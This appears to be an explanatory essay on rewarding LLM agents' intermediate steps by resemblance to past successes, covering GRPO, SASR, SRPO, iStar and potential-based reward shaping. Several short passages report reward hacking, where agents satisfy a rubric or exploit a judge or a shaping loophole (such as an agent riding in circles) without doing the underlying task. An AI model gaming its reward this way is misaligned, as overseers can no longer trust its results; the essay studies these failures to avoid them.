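# Rewarding AI agents for resembling past successes when progress cannot be checked

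## The problem of rewarding steps when progress cannot be checked

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour with higher scores, called rewards, more likely. Developers use this method to turn large language models into agents, which work through a task over many steps, running tools such as a search engine and reading the results. In some tasks, a program can test the agent's progress after every step. In others, such as proposing research or probing another model for weaknesses, no such test exists. Some researchers therefore reward steps for resembling earlier work that succeeded. This guides the agent throughout the task but risks teaching it to repeat past work.

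### One score for fifty steps

Suppose an agent has fifty steps to write a research proposal, say on a cheaper way to test drinking water for lead. At each step it can search the literature, read a paper, drop an idea, draft a page or stop. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard vocabulary. The *state* is the request plus everything that has happened since, an *action* is the agent's next move, and the *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The full sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*. An *outcome reward* is a single score for the finished proposal. An *intermediate reward* is a score for one step, given before anyone knows how the proposal will turn out.

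In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) built a smaller version of this agent. It takes at most five actions, and with each one it can search, stage a debate between simulated colleagues, overturn an assumption, write or stop. In the main version, only the final proposal earns a reward, which is the average of its scores for distance from earlier work, feasibility and relevance. Fifty steps would be ordinary for other agents. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts the usual range at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-repair setup that averaged about 64.

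A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The agent makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's reward R_i then becomes an *advantage*, its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

Training makes actions more likely if their attempt had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one. Suppose four water proposals score 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. All fifty steps behind the best proposal receive +1.4, including step 12, where the agent misread a paper, and the next six steps, which it wasted on that paper. The agent may have found an excellent paper at step 3 of the worst attempt, but the update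 still makes that search less likely.

Such errors average out over many attempts, because good steps turn up more often in good proposals. If the fifty steps contributed equally and independently to the final score, each would account for 2 percent of its variation, a correlation of about 0.14. The agent would need about two hundred attempts before the effect of one step was two standard errors from zero. Real attempts also take different paths, so step 12 in one has no counterpart in another.

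Pass-or-fail rewards provide even less information, because a group in which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training: every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as (1 − p)^G for an agent that succeeds with probability p on each of G attempts. For groups of eight, that is 66 percent at p = 0.05 and 92 percent at p = 0.01. A judge who marks proposals on a scale prevents most of these groups from receiving identical rewards, but the fifty steps still share one mark. According to *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a single rubric for a whole proposal also invites *reward hacking*, in which the agent learns to satisfy the rubric without doing the underlying work.

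### Tasks with a test partway through

Many tasks already come with a partial test, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, put it to use. Their agents work in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, with a limit of fifty turns. In one task the user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and two other alarms, Gym and Work, turned off. Three executable checks decide at the end whether the agent succeeded, and nothing prevents a developer from running them earlier. ProCredit runs them after every turn, takes progress Φ as the fraction that pass, and rewards turn t with the change:

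r_t = c(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with c = 0.5

Suppose one attempt reads the alarm list and stops, while another moves the wake-up alarm and turns off the Gym alarm but forgets the Work alarm. Both fail, so both get an outcome reward of zero. Under ProCredit, the first attempt still earns nothing, but the second earns 0.167 for each of its two useful turns, or 0.333 in total. An attempt that passes every check earns 1.5, of which 1 is for success and 0.5 is for progress. If the agent later undoes something it had right, progress drops and that turn's reward is negative.

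During training of a 4-billion-parameter model, attempts still differed in progress in 54.9 percent of the groups where every attempt failed, so the model could learn from them. The trained agent completed 71.5 percent of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5 percent for the best method that used outcomes alone, but this lead almost disappeared with the largest model. When Ma and colleagues instead added final progress to the score of the whole attempt, without crediting it to particular turns, the agent did not reliably beat plain GRPO.

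Hu and colleagues create a similar reward by building tasks backwards. They first generate a complete correct answer, hide it from the agent, and compare the agent's files with it after each turn. Because this measures progress only by the current files, two attempts that produce the same files in different ways get the same reward.

### Tasks without one

Nothing like this exists for the water proposal. Suppose that by step 20 the agent has a half-formed idea about living cells that change colour near lead. Whether this counts as progress depends on experiments that nobody has run. Kargupta and colleagues make the same point about long-term grant proposals, whose central ideas may need data that do not exist yet. A hidden answer would not help much either, because Liu and colleagues observe that many plausible solutions exist and none is uniquely correct.

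An agent's steps can be impossible to check even when its final answer can be checked. A search agent's reply to a factual question can be compared with the known answer, but there is no answer key for whether its third query was a good one. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a *process reward model*, which scores intermediate steps, for this case. On about 2,000 examples with steps labeled right or wrong, its accuracy was 0.613, the highest of the five models they compared. They also warn that higher step scores do not necessarily lead to better final answers. Zhang calls the difficulty of checking steps "weak local verifiability". In the survey's full-text sample, 32 of 42 training methods tried to deal with it, more than for any of the other five difficulties.

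When an agent's progress cannot be checked, developers can score its steps with a *success prior*, a model or statistic fitted to earlier successful trajectories. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) scores each step of a failed attempt by its similarity to a successful attempt at the same task. *SRPO* (2025), which concerns robots, gives a failed attempt more reward the closer it is to clusters of successful ones. In *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the reward for a situation rises with the share of its appearances that ended in success. A prior can be *frozen* before training or *refitted* during training to include the agent's own successes.

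For the proposal agent, the record might be a set of funded grants. Step 20 then earns a high reward if funded projects looked similar at that stage. Using living cells might be an excellent idea but earn little reward if it doesn't resemble those projects. Unlike the checks on the alarms, this reward also depends on the route the agent takes.

### Conformity, lost novelty and self-reinforcing bias

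*Conformity* means that the agent's behaviour moves towards the routes in the record, whether or not they are the best ones. *Lost novelty* means that the agent produces fewer useful results outside the record. *Self-reinforcing bias* means that an early accidental preference grows because the agent's own successes feed into the prior or policy that produces the next ones. These harms can easily occur together, but each can also occur alone.

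In a hypothetical record of funded water projects, 80 percent use electronic sensors, 20 percent use chemical strips, and none uses living cells. The agent writes a hundred proposals before training and a hundred after. Four of the living-cell proposals in the first hundred are useful.

| | Sensors | Strips | Living cells | Useful living-cell proposals | Entropy over routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
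| Before training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 4 | 1.05 |
| Conformity alone | 72 | 18 | 10 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Lost novelty alone | 40 | 20 | 40 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Self-reinforcing bias alone | 5 | 55 | 40 | 4 | 0.85 |

An agent can conform to the record without losing novelty if it gives up only weak living-cell ideas, in which case a funder looking for something new has lost nothing. The agent can also lose novelty without conforming, if it proposes living cells as often as before but skips the long search through biology papers that had made four such proposals useful. It skips the search because those steps resembled nothing in the record and so earned no reward.

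In the last row, chemical strips do well in an early batch by luck. The developers then refit the prior on the agent's successes, so strips get higher rewards and the agent proposes more of them. Sensors dominated the original record, so the agent is not drifting towards that record. If the developers ran the training again with different random numbers, sensors might win instead, whereas a frozen prior should pull the agent in the same direction every time.

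### What the measures pick up

The entropy in the table is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each route. It is zero when the agent always makes the same choice, 0.69 when it splits evenly between two, and 0.20 when it splits 95 to 5. *Policy entropy* applies the formula to the agent's choices in a given state, usually its choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Low entropy is a sign of *diversity collapse*, the concentration of outputs on a few solutions, whatever the cause. In the table, entropy falls in two rows but does not change in the row where the useful new ideas disappear.

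Another weakness of token entropy is that it counts two wordings of one plan as variety. Comparing whole outputs is one remedy. The measure in *SetPO* (2026) converts each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity between pairs of outputs. Lower average similarity is treated as more variety. But the average can be low even when the outputs express only two ideas, if they form two tight clusters that are far apart.

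Counting distinct strategies avoids that problem. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026), a second model judges whether two solutions to a mathematics problem use the same approach. Solutions that do are grouped together, and the measure is the number of groups divided by the number of solutions. *DyJR* (2026) gave each method of reasoning its own label and counted the distinct labels among 32 answers per question. After GRPO, 95 percent of questions had only one. A count alone can still miss differences, since it is three in every row of the water table.

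None of these numbers measures the quality of the outputs, so researchers also compare the average result with the best of several. For tasks with right answers they use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that solves each of two problems half the time averages 50 percent, as does an agent that always solves the first and never the second. With eight attempts per problem, the first agent will almost always solve both, while the second will still solve only one. For proposals, the equivalent is the highest mark among k, which matters a good deal if a laboratory will fund only one of them. However, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that on a single problem pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt is correct. An agent that finds ten different correct solutions therefore scores no better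 than one that repeats a single solution, if both are correct equally often.

### When the prior is to blame

If these measures fall after training with a success prior, the prior is not necessarily the cause, because training on outcomes alone also narrows behaviour. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes runs in which success on the first attempt rises while success over many attempts drops. The prior could increase or reduce this narrowing. Measuring its effect requires comparing two agents trained from the same starting model, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts, one with only the outcome reward and the other with the prior's reward added.

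Comparing the alarm-setting agents only before and after training can give a misleading picture of what progress rewards do. Ma and colleagues measured the entropy of the 4-billion-parameter model's output on ordinary turns, where the tool reported neither an error nor progress. In the middle stretch of those outputs, entropy was 0.57 before training, 0.37 after training with progress rewards, and 0.24 after training with GRPO on outcomes alone. Entropy therefore fell by a third with progress rewards, but they preserved variety that ordinary training would have removed.

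The comparison also has to include the starting model. Rath and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics, once with GRPO and once on its own shortest correct answers. On hard problems, the GRPO version got more first attempts right than the other version, but neither beat the starting model. Comparing only the two trained versions would have made GRPO look like an improvement.

A researcher also cannot take the outcome-only figure from someone else's experiment. In that study, GRPO lowered every diversity measure, while the other method, which also learned only from final answers, raised them. Other groups have found that GRPO increases token entropy in larger models.

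Even if two agents are well matched, comparing them cannot show whether rewarding resemblance to success caused the harm or whether any reward at every step would have done the same. A third agent, given step rewards of the same size from a scrambled record, could distinguish these explanations. Testing for self-reinforcing bias requires several training runs of each agent, because a single run cannot distinguish a preference from an accident that training amplified. Such bias should make final strategies vary more across runs with a refitted prior than across runs trained on outcomes alone.

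## How past successes are turned into rewards

Developers have built success priors in three main ways. They count how often each state led to success, measure how similar an attempt is to successful ones, or train a model on the agent's better and worse attempts. These methods can give opposite scores to a step that resembles nothing in the record, and that score strongly influences whether the agent tries new routes or avoids them.

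### Counting successes and failures

*Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method called SASR. It counts how many times each state has appeared in successful trajectories (N_S) and in failed ones (N_F). The simplest score would be the success rate, N_S / (N_S + N_F), but then a state that had appeared only once, in an attempt that happened to succeed, would get a perfect score. SASR instead draws the score at random from a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the numbers from 0 to 1 and narrows as the counts grow:

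r ~ Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1), with average (N_S + 1) / (N_S + N_F + 2)

The agent's reward at each step is then R_task + λf(r), where R_task is the task's own reward, f rescales r to a chosen range, and λ sets its weight. SASR adds the score itself at every step, so the added rewards don't cancel over a whole attempt the way they do in potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a score.

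Here are the scores for three states with different histories:

| State | Successes | Failures | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Always fails | 0 | 20 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| Never seen | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |

Early in training almost every attempt fails, so most known states look like the one in the second row. An unseen state then earns about eleven times as much as a known one, which encourages the agent to explore. But a known state's average score rises above 0.5 as soon as it has more successes than failures. Once most known states have reached that point later in training, an unseen state earns less than a known one, and the same formula discourages exploration.

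The random draw softens this change. The unseen state's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is still higher than the usually successful state's score one time in four.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups methods like SASR with exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, because both change their rewards as the agent gains experience. A typical exploration bonus fades as a state becomes familiar, while SASR can eventually reward familiar states more than new ones.

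SASR refits its prior throughout training. When it reuses an old step, it recomputes the score with the latest counts. The agent also still receives the task's own reward, so it benefits from succeeding even on a route with a low score.

A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so SASR estimates the counts from how similar a state is to stored ones. The published formula averages this similarity separately over the successful and the failed states, then multiplies both averages by the total number of states seen. This gives rare successes extra weight. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and all attempts are equally long and begin in the same position. Plain counting gives that position an average score of 0.02, but the published formula gives it 0.5, the same as an unseen state. Under this formula, unseen states have an advantage only over states that are more typical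 of failure than of success.

The experiments compared SASR with ten other methods on 14 tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games, in which the agent earned a reward only for reaching a goal. SASR had the best or joint-best score on 12 of them. In a task where a four-legged robot has to stand up, it scored 94.9, while the same learning algorithm without the added reward scored 31.6. Intermediate values of λ, the weight on the added reward, worked best. With λ at 0.2, the added reward was too small to separate good states from bad ones, and with λ at 1, its randomness began to obscure the task's own reward.

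Performance also fell when the experimenters replaced the random draw with the plain success rate. But this change removed both the randomness and the score of 0.5 for unseen states, so it's unclear which helped.

### What an unseen state should score

An earlier method provides a better test of the score for unseen states. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) trained a classifier to distinguish examples of finished tasks, such as a door opened to the right angle, from the states the agent visited. The agent's entire reward was the classifier's estimate that a state was a success. The paper compared this method with VICE, an older one that uses an ordinary classifier in the same way.

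An ordinary classifier can give an unseen state a score near zero, because nothing in its training data rules that out. MURAL approximates a more cautious procedure, which fits the classifier twice for each state it scores, once with the state labeled a success and once with it labeled a failure. It then compares how probable each fitted classifier makes its own label. If the state is far from all the data, both labels fit equally well and the score is 0.5. When states have nothing in common, so that the classifier learns about each one separately, the score is

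(G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

where G is how often the state appears among the examples and N is how often the agent has visited it. This is SASR's average with different counts. The difference matters for states on the way to a goal, because N includes visits that led to success. A useful halfway state that isn't among the examples falls from 0.5 to 0.33 after one visit and to 0.08 after ten, even if every visit ended well. In practice the classifier also learns from similar states, which can keep the score of a promising halfway state higher.

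On two mazes and five tasks with simulated robots, MURAL often learned faster than VICE and reached better final results. In one comparison, VICE rewarded the agent for being close to the goal in a straight line, and the agent got stuck. The MURAL agent explored around such traps while visiting only about 70 percent of the possible states. The agent did poorly when Li and colleagues removed the success examples from the cautious classifier, so that its score reflected only novelty, and added that score to an ordinary classifier's reward.

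MURAL and VICE used the same kind of examples, so comparing them gives fairly good evidence that how a method treats unfamiliar states can determine whether the agent explores or gets stuck. In both, the examples stayed fixed while the classifier kept learning from the agent's new states. Neither method gave the agent a separate reward for finishing the task.

### Measuring the distance to success

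*SRPO* trains robot arms and scores whole attempts. A simulator first marks each attempt in a batch as a success or a failure. A video model then turns the recording of each attempt into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the successful ones. If some successes place object A before object B and others do the reverse, each order can form its own cluster. For a failed attempt, SRPO measures the squared distance d to the nearest cluster centre. The reward g is:

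- g = 1 for a success
- g = 0.8 × σ(−(d − mean(d)) / std(d)) for a failure

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the failed attempts. The published formula lacks the minus sign, but the paper's text is clear that a smaller distance should earn a larger reward.

Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and the other three are at distances of 2, 4 and 9 from it. The table compares SRPO with outcome-only GRPO, which gives every failure a reward of zero.

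| Attempt | Distance | SRPO reward | SRPO advantage | Outcome-only advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | – | 1.00 | +1.48 | +1.73 |
| Close failure | 2 | 0.59 | +0.11 | −0.58 |
| Middling failure | 4 | 0.47 | −0.29 | −0.58 |
| Unusual failure | 9 | 0.16 | −1.30 | −0.58 |

The distance reward makes the close failure slightly more likely in future and more than doubles the penalty on the unusual failure. Unlike SASR, SRPO has no early period in which it favours unfamiliar attempts. Because SRPO compares failures with one another, the most distant one gets a low score even if all of them were close to succeeding.

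SRPO protects unusual attempts that succeed, because a success always earns 1 and a failure never earns more than 0.8. The extra penalty falls on new approaches that don't work yet. If a new approach needs several failed versions first, SRPO may discourage it before the agent gets it to work.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the starting model had learned from one demonstration per task and succeeded 48.9 percent of the time. Training with SRPO raised this to 99.2 percent. Ordinary reinforcement learning also helps, so the distance reward accounts for only part of that gain. But when the experimenters varied the maximum reward for failures, 0.8 worked best and zero worst.

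SRPO refits its prior with every batch, using only the agent's latest successes. *SRPO*'s supplement tests a frozen version, which measures distance to 50 expert trajectories per task. This version learned faster than GRPO at first but levelled off below the full method, even after nearly 1.4 times as many training steps. *SRPO* attributes this to fixed examples limiting exploration. That is plausible, but the test also replaced the agent's own successes with an expert's, and either change could have caused the lower result. The test measured how often the agent succeeded but not how varied its methods were.

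In a separate test of variety, a model trained with SRPO moved the arm through regions that a model trained to imitate a full set of demonstrations never reached. But the test didn't include a model trained on outcomes alone, so it can't show whether the distance reward made the arm's movements more or less varied.

The distance also depends on the model that encodes the attempts. Training stalled at a success rate of around 85 percent when a general-purpose model called ImageBind replaced the video model. If an encoder for research proposals mainly picked up the topic, a proposal based on living cells would be far from every proposal based on sensors, however good its reasoning.

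A high success rate doesn't prove that the distance measures progress, because a reward can improve an agent without measuring progress faithfully (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, 2026). SRPO's developers therefore tested the score on recordings of 700 successful and 300 failed attempts. In the successful recordings, it rose at 99 percent of the steps. However, they had chosen only successes that moved steadily towards the goal, leaving out any in which the robot dropped an object and had to pick it up again. The test can't show how the score responds to detours that end in success, and a long research project may contain many such detours.

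Some distance rules reward novelty once an attempt has succeeded. *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) applies one to language models, comparing answers by the direction in which training on each would change the model. The method also checks whether each final answer is correct. Differing from the other correct answers increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

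Failed attempts can also earn rewards without resembling past successes. *RetroAgent* (2026) gives an attempt extra reward only if its estimated progress exceeds the best group result so far on the same task. This method does not inherently disadvantage unusual routes, but it needs a believable estimate of progress, which open-ended tasks lack.

### Learning from ranked attempts

Exact counts are of little use in a conversation because the same state rarely comes up twice. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead train a process reward model alongside the agent. Their method is now called iStar, but an earlier version was called OPRL.

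The agent makes several attempts at a task, and a program or another model sorts them into better and worse ones. iStar forms pairs of one better and one worse attempt. It then trains the process reward model, which is itself a language model, to raise the probability of the better attempt relative to the worse one. The reward for an action a is

r(a) = β ln(π_PRM(a) / π_old(a))

where π_PRM(a) is the probability that the reward model gives the action, π_old(a) is its probability under the agent's policy before the update, and β sets the scale. If the reward model gives an action a probability of 0.3 and the agent gives it 0.2, the reward is 0.41β. If the reward model gives it only 0.1, the reward is −0.69β.

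iStar standardises these rewards across all the steps in a group of attempts and adds them, with a weight α, to the usual advantage from the final result:

A = A_outcome + αA_step

The outcome reward therefore remains, and the prior is refitted at every training step on the agent's own attempts.

This formula has no fixed score, such as 0.5, for unfamiliar actions. Their rewards can fall when other actions become more likely, because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose the proposal agent searches patents with probability 0.5, reads reviews with probability 0.3 and looks into cell biology with probability 0.2. Patent searches appear in the better attempts, so the reward model raises their probability to 0.7. If the other two shrink in proportion, cell biology drops to 0.12 and its reward becomes −0.51β, although no attempt has tried it. In a real network the other probabilities may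 not shrink in proportion, so an unfamiliar action's reward could be higher or lower than this.

In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an agent trained with iStar bought the right product 86.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for the same algorithm using only outcome rewards. On a box-pushing puzzle, iStar scored 91.7 percent, compared with 86.3 percent. How the rewards are combined seems to matter. In a single run on WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before calculating advantages gave 81.3 percent, while calculating the two advantages separately gave 89.1 percent.

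Liu and colleagues also tested iStar on SOTOPIA, a task where no program can check success. Two agents with private goals hold a conversation, and the language model GPT-4o scores from 0 to 10 how well they achieve those goals. In hard scenarios with GPT-4o as the partner, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 7.16 when trained with iStar, compared with 6.68 under plain GRPO. When the model talked to itself, the scores were 8.06 and 7.92. Liu and colleagues describe these gains as 48 and 14 percent, but they are 0.48 and 0.14 points, or about 7 and 2 percent. The 0.14-point gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

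The paper calls its training loop "self-reinforcing" because better attempts produce better pairs, which produce better step rewards. The loop could also strengthen an irrelevant habit if the better attempts happened to share it.

### When nobody can check success

In the benchmark experiments with SASR and SRPO, a simulator or game could determine whether the agent had reached its goal. The experiments used this result both to sort attempts into successes and failures for the prior and to reward the agent for succeeding, whatever route it had taken. For a research proposal, a judge would have to make this decision, so a single mistake would affect the agent's reward twice.

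Suppose the four attempts in the SRPO table are proposals for testing water, and the unusual one, at distance 9, is a good idea that uses living cells. A reliable check would give it a reward of 1. If the judge wrongly rejects it, its reward is 0.16 and its advantage is −1.30. With outcome rewards alone, the same mistake would give it an advantage of −0.58.

More data doesn't necessarily correct a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 80 percent of good proposals and 30 percent of weak ones. If only one in ten proposals that pass through a certain state is good, the judge will approve 35 percent of them. After a hundred such proposals, SASR's score for the state would average about 0.35, with a standard deviation below 0.05. The many labels make the score look precise, but it is more than three times the true success rate.

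The judge's pass mark also changes how a counting method treats novelty. SASR favours unseen states only while most known states fail, and on a task without a clear goal, the developer decides what counts as failure. In SOTOPIA, iStar treated a conversation as a positive example if it scored above 6. Before any training, one of the starting models already averaged 6.77 when talking to itself and 7.30 when talking to GPT-4o. If SASR used the same pass mark, most known states might count as successful from the start, and unseen states would not get their early advantage unless the developer raised the pass mark.

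A developer could use a language model as the judge, or train one to predict which papers will gather citations. Either may become less reliable as the agent learns to produce work unlike anything the judge has seen. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate websites and apps, a system called WebRL addresses this by training its reward model on the agent's own trajectories, which leaves the agent fewer unfamiliar cases to exploit. But the survey still describes keeping judges reliable through long training as an open problem.

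The final evaluation needs a different judge as well. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that testing an agent with the same family of judges that supplied its training reward is circular. It recommends an unrelated judge, human ratings kept out of training, or a related result that a program can check. Without one of these, a higher score could be the result of reward hacking.

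Waiting for real results would avoid some of these problems, but a funded project may take years to succeed or fail. Until then, a developer can keep the prior fitted to old projects whose results are known, or refit it on new proposals that only a judge has assessed. If the developer doesn't trust any judge enough to reward the final proposal, the prior becomes the agent's only source of reward, as in MURAL, and a good proposal reached by an unfamiliar route would get no extra reward for its quality.

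## When the added reward changes what the agent is trained to do

Training moves an agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If part of that reward comes from resembling past successes, the behaviour that earns the most may no longer be the best for the task. Whether this happens depends on the size of the added reward, the length of the task, and whether later steps cancel what earlier steps earned.

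### A bonus at every step

Suppose the water-testing agent can take two routes. The familiar route uses electronic sensors and leads to a proposal with a true value of 0.6, while the new route uses living cells and leads to one with a true value of 0.9. At every step, the developer adds a bonus of λ times the step's resemblance to funded projects, which is 1 on the familiar route and 0.2 on the new one.

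In a one-step task the totals are 0.6 + λ and 0.9 + 0.2λ, so the familiar route earns more once λ exceeds 0.375. The agent collects the bonus at every step, so this threshold falls to 0.0375 in a ten-step task and 0.0075 in a fifty-step task. A bonus much smaller than the final reward can therefore determine which route earns more in a long task.

The agent may also be able to change the number of steps. With λ at 0.02, the new route earns 0.94 on a ten-step task and the familiar route earns 0.80. But if the agent can stretch either route to twenty steps, for example by reading more papers than it needs, the familiar route earns more, 1.00 against 0.98. An early agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle exploited a similar loophole. It rode in circles because it was rewarded for moving towards its goal and not penalised for moving away.

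### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. Their solution gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

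(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the added rewards are summed with discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that N steps leave γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so subtracting Φ(s₀) changes the total by the same amount for every policy. If the final potential is always zero, that is the only change, and the best policy stays the same.

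Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task. SASR, which adds its score at every step, and SRPO, which rewards failures for being close to successes, both lack this form. Such a reward can still be harmless in some tasks, as a λ of 0.01 is in the ten-step example. But a developer who doesn't know the true values of the routes can't tell whether λ is small enough.

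Defining Φ as λ times the resemblance turns the bonus in the example into a potential. With γ set to 1 and a resemblance of 0.5 at the start, the first step along the familiar route adds 0.5λ to the reward, the next eight add nothing, and the last subtracts λ. On the new route, the first step subtracts 0.3λ and the last subtracts 0.2λ. The total is −0.5λ on both routes.

| Added reward | Familiar route | New route | Familiar route wins if |
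|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | never |
| Bonus, one step | 0.6 + λ | 0.9 + 0.2λ | λ > 0.375 |
| Bonus, ten steps | 0.6 + 10λ | 0.9 + 2λ | λ > 0.0375 |
| Potential, zero at the end | 0.6 − 0.5λ | 0.9 − 0.5λ | never |
| Potential, not zero at the end | 0.6 + 0.5λ | 0.9 − 0.3λ | λ > 0.375 |

The last row shows what happens when the final potential is not set to zero. Grześ gives a more extreme case with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any γ above about 0.1, the agent prefers the ending with a reward of 0. Leaving out the added reward on the final step doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the endings can have the same imbalance. Any constant works as the final potential when γ is 1, but when γ is smaller, a nonzero constant leaves a remainder that varies with the number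 of steps. The rule of setting the final potential to zero applies wherever an attempt stops, including at a step limit.

Splitting a task into stages can also break the cancellation. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's progress score as the potential and conclude that even badly wrong scores can't change the best policy. They confirmed this in a three-state example with scores up to twenty times the task's reward. But their score measures progress on the current subgoal, so an agent can finish one subgoal at 1 and begin the next at 0 without the drop being subtracted from its reward. Each completed subgoal then leaves a lasting bonus. The example had no subgoals, so it did not test for this problem. Scoring the new state by the new subgoal would restore the cancellation. The same problem could affect a research agent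 with separate priors for searching, drafting and revising.

### Rewarding an agent for checking its work

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) applies the theorem to a controller that directs a language model. At each step the controller chooses one of seven operations, such as retrieving information, drafting, checking or submitting, and the language model carries it out. Yi and Song prove that when the potential is zero at the final step, shaping shifts the expected reward of every controller by the same constant, even if the potential depends on the step number.

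They also give a counterexample for rewards attached to particular actions. In a one-step task, submitting earns 1, while checking leads to a bad result and earns 0. Any bonus above 1 for checking makes checking the better choice. Checking rarely ruins a real task, so the example proves only that such a bonus can change the best policy. But a success prior could unintentionally create a milder version of this problem. If most attempts in the record included a check, checking would look like success even where it wasted a step.

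Yi and Song trained their controller on final scores alone, so their experiments don't test shaping. They do show that a pattern may help little by itself. In eight settings, forcing a check before every submission changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.3 percentage points. The trained controller gained 10.0 points on coding, 13.2 on database questions and 18.2 on simulated retail service, although it checked in fewer than one in five attempts. In the other five settings, its accuracy changed by less than 3 points. It may have learned when a check was useful, but its other behavior changed too.

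### A wrong score as a reward and as a potential

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, directly compared two ways of adding a learned score to the task's reward for simulated robot arms. They had a small model that processes both images and text choose which of two images was closer to a described goal, and trained another model to turn these choices into a score. Some agents received the score itself on top of the task's reward, while others received it as a potential set to zero at the end of the episode.

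In two of the five main tasks, adding the score directly to the reward helped about as much as using it as a potential. In the other three, adding it directly interfered with learning, while using it as a potential still sped learning up. Label accuracy does not explain the difference. In a separate test, the image model was correct 70 percent of the time on a stove-burner task, where adding the score directly hurt learning, and only 55 percent of the time on a window task, where it helped. A developer therefore can't assume that a fairly accurate score is safe to add directly.

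Müller and Kudenko also tried labels with a fixed accuracy on a door-opening task. Even when every label was wrong, agents that used the score as a potential learned to open the door. They started slowly but ended up ahead of agents with no added reward, possibly because the wrong scores made them explore more. These results support the theorem. However, the score measured closeness to a described goal rather than resemblance to past work, and the simulator could always confirm success.

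### When the agent never finds the best route

The theorem guarantees that a potential does not change which policy is best, but an agent with a limited number of attempts may never find that policy, and the potential affects its search. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why for Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. He proves that potential-based rewards affect the agent's choices in the same way as leaving the rewards alone and raising the initial estimates in each state s by Φ(s).

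The proof compares the corrections that two agents make to their estimates after the same step. The first agent's correction includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as part of its shaped reward. The second agent's correction includes the same amount, which comes from the difference between its initial estimates. The two agents' estimates in any state s therefore always differ by Φ(s), whatever the action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order.

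A potential thus acts as a first guess, which experience gradually replaces only on routes the agent tries. In the two-route example with λ at 1, the initial estimates are 0.5 for both choices at the start, 1 along the familiar route and 0.2 along the new one. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. If it tries living cells first, that estimate drops and the agent switches to sensors. The estimate for sensors rises at first, then settles at its true value of 0.6, and the agent never returns to living cells. If the agent starts with sensors, their estimate also settles at 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 for living cells, so it never tries living cells. If all estimates had started at zero, the route it settled on would have depended on chance.

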